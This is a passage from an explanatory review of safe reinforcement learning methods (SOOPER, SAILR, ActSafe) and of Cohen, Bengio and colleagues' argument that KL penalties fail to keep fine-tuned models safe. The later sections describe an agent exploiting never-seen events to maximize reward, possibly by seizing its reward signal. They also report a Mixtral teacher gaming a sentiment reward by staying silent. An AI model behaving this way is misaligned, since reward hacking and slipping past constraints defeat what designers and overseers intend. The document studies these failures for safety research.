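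$$J_c(\bar{\pi}_n) \le d \quad \text{in every episode } n$$

where *J*<sub>c</sub> is the expected discounted cost.

The argument in the table works well when outcomes are predictable, but has a weak point when they are random. Suppose the first action is equally likely to lead to a state where the base policy would cost 18 or one where it would cost 0. The expected cost is 9, so the gate accepts the action. If the agent reaches the first state, the base policy takes over and the episode costs 18. If it reaches the second, the cost so far is still 0, so the gate lets the learned policy use almost all of the 10 units allowed. The average cost is then nearly 14. The proof treats episodes with and without a fallback separately, which doesn't seem to exclude this case. An extra condition would help, such as a rule that the learned policy may not incur more cost because of earlier good luck.

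Like any budget for expected cost, this one still allows rare disasters. If the designer assigns a cost of 1,000 to wrecking the robot, a budget of 10 allows a wreck in up to 1% of episodes. Over 100 independent episodes, the chance of at least one wreck could be as high as 63%. Wendl and colleagues leave stricter limits on entering particular states to future work.

The second theorem concerns the reward lost during learning. If π\* is the best policy that respects the budget, the total loss over *N* episodes satisfies

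$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\bar{\pi}_n)\big) \le O\!\left(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}\right)$$

where *J*<sub>r</sub> is the expected return and Γ measures how much the agent can still learn about the environment from about *N* log *N* observations. If Γ were constant, the bound would grow as √*N*, much like CUCRL2's, and the average loss per episode would approach zero. In fact Γ grows with *N*, and the bound on the average approaches zero only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of *N*.

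Both results depend on several assumptions:

- **Calibrated model:** with high probability, the true dynamics always lie within the model's confidence intervals.
- **Smooth dynamics:** the next state, reward and cost change gradually with the state and action, at rates with known limits. The dynamics must also be regular enough for the agent to generalize from limited data.
- **Simple noise:** the randomness is Gaussian and independent from step to step.
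- **Safe base policy:** the base policy respects the budget from the usual starting states in every model that is plausible before online training. From any state, its expected cost must also be no higher than the best policy's.

The last requirement is stronger than it looks. Suppose the robot has used 5 units and the best policy could finish for 2 more, but the base policy would need 6. The gate then calls the base policy, even though the best policy could finish at a total of 7. Wendl and colleagues note that, with such a base policy, SOOPER converges to the best policy among those from which the base policy can still rescue the agent.

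Wendl and colleagues tested a version that replaces the theoretical model with an ensemble of neural networks and uses their disagreement as σ. This only approximates calibration, and if the networks share an error, σ can be small even when their predictions are wrong. The networks are also not guaranteed to satisfy the smoothness conditions.

The noise assumption matters less in practice. The team disturbed every action by a random amount of up to 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1. The base policies had trained without this disturbance, but SOOPER still stayed within its budgets on all the simulated tasks and performed about as well as before.

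### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

The main experiments used five simulated tasks: making a humanoid walk, making a simpler two-legged robot walk, swinging up a pole on a cart, steering a robot between hazards, and driving a race car around obstacles. The base policies came from simulators with the wrong dynamics, for example with a different pole length or motor strength. The agents then trained online in the correct environment.

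Costs counted unsafe events, such as exceeding a joint limit or entering a hazard zone. On the race car task, the cost of hitting an obstacle was the car's kinetic energy, so faster crashes had higher costs. These costs directly measure simulated harm, or at least behaviour that could damage a robot.

Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with three methods, starting all of them from the same base policy. One was SAILR, an earlier fallback-based method that Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*. The other two, CRPO and a primal-dual method, are standard ways to learn under a cost budget, but they don't guarantee staying within it during training.

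Over five random seeds, SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the budget on all five tasks throughout training. On each task, it improved on the base policy at least as much as any other method that stayed within the budget. The reported costs are averages over batches of 128 episodes, so some individual episodes may have exceeded the limit, which the theorem also allows.

In a vision task, the agent had to swing up the pole using three consecutive greyscale images of 64 × 64 pixels. The dynamics model predicted the internal representation of a pretrained image network rather than pixels. SOOPER again stayed within the budget and came close to the best possible performance. It also did better than the other methods when the base policy had learned offline from two million recorded steps of a navigation task.

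The team then trained a real remote-controlled race car, sending it 60 commands per second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, and delays in its motors and in the motion tracking made it harder to control. The base policy came from a physics simulator. After training, the car earned about twice the base policy's reward, and its average cost over five seeds stayed within the budget throughout training. In a second experiment, the base policy was trained offline on about ten minutes of real driving, and online training again raised the reward within the budget. This is stronger evidence than most gated methods have, because the online learning took place on hardware and the team measured cost separately from reward.

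In one simulated test, a good base policy sped up learning as well as preventing accidents. The robot had to find a goal half the size of the one the policy had trained on. With this policy, SOOPER stayed within the budget and learned quickly. SAILR with a hand-written fallback that only brakes also stayed within the budget but learned more slowly, even though its learned policy started from the same pretrained policy. Braking keeps the robot safe but provides no data on how to reach the goal. Learners that started from scratch didn't succeed within 200 episodes, whichever fallback they used.

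### Comparing added risk with SAILR

SAILR's gate compares the risk of the proposed action with that of the base action. In this method, *Q*<sub>c</sub>(*s*, *a*) estimates the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, with later failures discounted, if the agent takes action *a* and then follows the base policy. The base policy takes over if

$$Q_c(s, a_\pi) - Q_c(s, a_b) > \eta$$

where η is a threshold. With η = 0.05, the gate accepts an action that raises the risk from 10% to 14% and rejects one that raises it to 16%.

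SAILR's test compares each action separately and ignores the risk added by earlier ones. Ten actions in a row could each add 4 percentage points of risk and pass, and the total risk might rise by 40 points. SOOPER would count any cost already incurred and compare the total with the budget. But SAILR needs no dynamics model or smoothness assumptions. It requires the base policy to be safe only from the usual starting states, and it requires that an agent that enters an unsafe state stay there for the rest of the episode.

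SAILR's learner also trains as if the episode ended at the fallback, but it receives a fixed penalty of −1 there, whether the base policy would have done well or badly afterwards. If the learner finds a policy within ε of the best for this modified task, Wagener and colleagues prove two bounds for running that policy without the gate. Its probability of failure is at most ε higher than the base policy's, and its return falls short of that of any comparison policy π\* by at most

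$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P(\pi^*) + \varepsilon$$

where *P*(π\*) is the probability that the gate would ever have overridden π\*.

The first bound is useful if the base policy is available only during training, for example because it needs a powerful computer. The second bound shows how much a strict gate can reduce the return. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. If the gate would override the best policy in 1% of episodes, the shortfall is at most 2 + ε. If it would do so in half of them, the bound is 100, which is uninformative because the shortfall can't exceed 100 anyway.

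In simulated robotics tasks, SAILR had far fewer unsafe training episodes than standard constrained methods. Wendl and colleagues object that SAILR's performance guarantee depends on interventions becoming rare, and that its theory gives no conditions under which they do. SOOPER's second theorem is meant to fill this gap by showing that the gate interferes less with the best policy as the model improves.

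### Choosing whole policies with ActSafe

A learner can also stay safe without a gate at each step. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) checks a whole policy before running it, and allows it only if its expected cost stays within the budget in every plausible model of the environment. The agent starts from a known safe policy, but no fallback takes over during an episode.

ActSafe first ignores the task's reward and chooses the safe policies whose outcomes are most uncertain. As its model improves, more policies qualify as safe. After a set number of episodes, the agent switches to maximizing reward. The ActSafe paper proves that, with high probability, every episode respects the budget and the final policy is close to the best one the agent could safely reach. But the bound on the number of exploratory episodes contains the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length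 can multiply the bound by 64.

On two small simulated tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no safety cost during ten exploratory episodes, while the same method without pessimism did. However, ActSafe's caution lowered its final reward. The model for these tasks was a Gaussian process, which is close to what the theory assumes.

For larger tasks with camera images, ActSafe used neural networks and first collected 200,000 steps of data without penalizing unsafe behaviour. The paper argues that a network with random weights has too little information to be safe, and that a developer could supervise this phase. Afterwards, ActSafe broke its constraints much less than the other methods, although one of them earned slightly more reward. Its claim of safe learning therefore excludes the initial phase, when an untrained agent is most dangerous. SOOPER covers this phase by starting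 from a base policy that has already been trained elsewhere.

SOOPER also earns task reward while it explores, whereas ActSafe may perform arbitrarily badly until its first phase ends. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team at ETH Zurich, drop the exploration bonus in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They sample a limited number of plausible dynamics models and require the policy to be safe in all of them. They prove safety during learning under regularity conditions and report safe exploration on real robots.

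### Is it safe to stay close to the base policy?

Some methods have no fallback and instead keep the learned policy similar to the base policy. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_b) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_b(a)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and grows when the learned policy often chooses actions that the base policy rarely would. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Training either penalizes the learner in proportion to the divergence or sets a fixed limit on it.

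If the base policy would never take some action, any finite limit on the divergence rules that action out for the learned policy too. But if the base policy gives the action even a tiny probability, the protection can be weak. Suppose that probability is one in a billion. Raising it to 50% costs

$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{10^{-9}} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{1-10^{-9}} \approx 9.7 \text{ nats}$$

so a limit of 10 nats allows it. A penalty is weaker still, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. Rana and colleagues remark that such penalties speed up learning but give only limited guarantees of safety during training.

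Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the protection fails systematically when the base policy imitates a trusted one. Their main example is language models. Developers train a model to predict human text, then fine-tune it with reinforcement learning, using a KL penalty to keep it close to the original.

A policy can stay close to the imitator and still be far from the people the imitator copies. Suppose a trusted operator never presses a certain button, but the imitator is uncertain about this and presses it 0.1% of the time. A learned policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the operator, because it sometimes presses the button.

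New situations make this much worse. Suppose operators have controlled a dishwasher robot for a year without a power cut. One theory of their behaviour is that they load dishes carefully. Another is that they load dishes carefully until the first power cut and afterwards do whatever maximizes the robot's reward signal. Both fit the year of data equally well. An ideal Bayesian imitator gives more weight to the simpler theory but can't rule out the other. If the second theory takes 20 more bits to write as a program, it gets about a millionth of the weight of the first.

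A learner that wants reward can exploit this. After the first power cut, it can follow the second theory for good, at a total cost of at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats. The proof generalizes this construction. For any event *E* that has never happened before, some policy gets nearly the maximum reward after *E*, and its divergence from the imitator is at most about

$$K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + \text{constant}$$

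bits. *K* is the length of the shortest program that computes something, and *U* is the reward function. The third term covers a number that the program needs as input, namely the reward it aims for, *v*, times the probability ξ that the imitator gave to the history so far. Near-maximal reward is a danger here because the reward is usually an imperfect description of what the designer wants. An agent might get the most reward by taking control of the reward signal itself.

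The bound doesn't depend on how careful the operators were or on how long the agent will run. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions missing from even enormous datasets.

### A teacher that stops talking

They looked for the same pattern in Mixtral, a real language model. One copy played a student in a written conversation, and a fine-tuned copy played the teacher. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies were, and higher scores earned the teacher more reward. They limited the teacher's total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation.

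With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the program scored an empty reply as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. The first few silences used much of the budget, but after that the original model also predicted silence, so staying silent added almost no KL divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less reliably.

A budget of 10 nats lets a policy follow any pattern that the original model produces at least once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers go silent that often. If they are right, the fine-tuned model moved further from human behaviour than from the model that imitates humans, as the theory predicts.

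Another language model compared pairs of conversations and preferred the original teacher to the 10-nat version 85% of the time and to the 20-nat version 89% of the time. These preferences measure quality, and nobody was harmed. Spreading the same budget over a longer conversation didn't reduce the share of silent replies, which stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, so a small average divergence per word can be misleading.

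Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. It shows a learner steering an imitator into a simple, unhelpful pattern that earns high reward, but not that the most rewarding behaviour is generally simple, which the argument also needs. The theorem is about an ideal imitator that no computer can run, and a real network might give far less weight to strange theories about its demonstrators. They reply that the ideal imitator is an extremely careful and open-minded reasoner, so we should worry about similar failures as real systems come closer to that ideal.

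Measuring the difference between policies in another way doesn't solve the problem. A limit on total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability, is worse because it can make an action likely even if a perfectly trusted base policy would never take it.

The proposed solution is a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three models assign probabilities of 100%, 90% and 80% to "continue" and 0%, 10% and 20% to "swerve". The imitator then gives "continue" 80% and "swerve" 0%, and with the remaining 20% probability it asks a person for help. If the true demonstrator is among the models, any policy within a given KL limit of this imitator is also within that limit of the demonstrator. Such a policy can't take an action that the demonstrator would never take.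 As in the mentor-based methods, requests for help become rare over time.

No one can run this imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. An ensemble might be a step towards one, but they are reluctant to recommend it where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that its members cover all the important possibilities.
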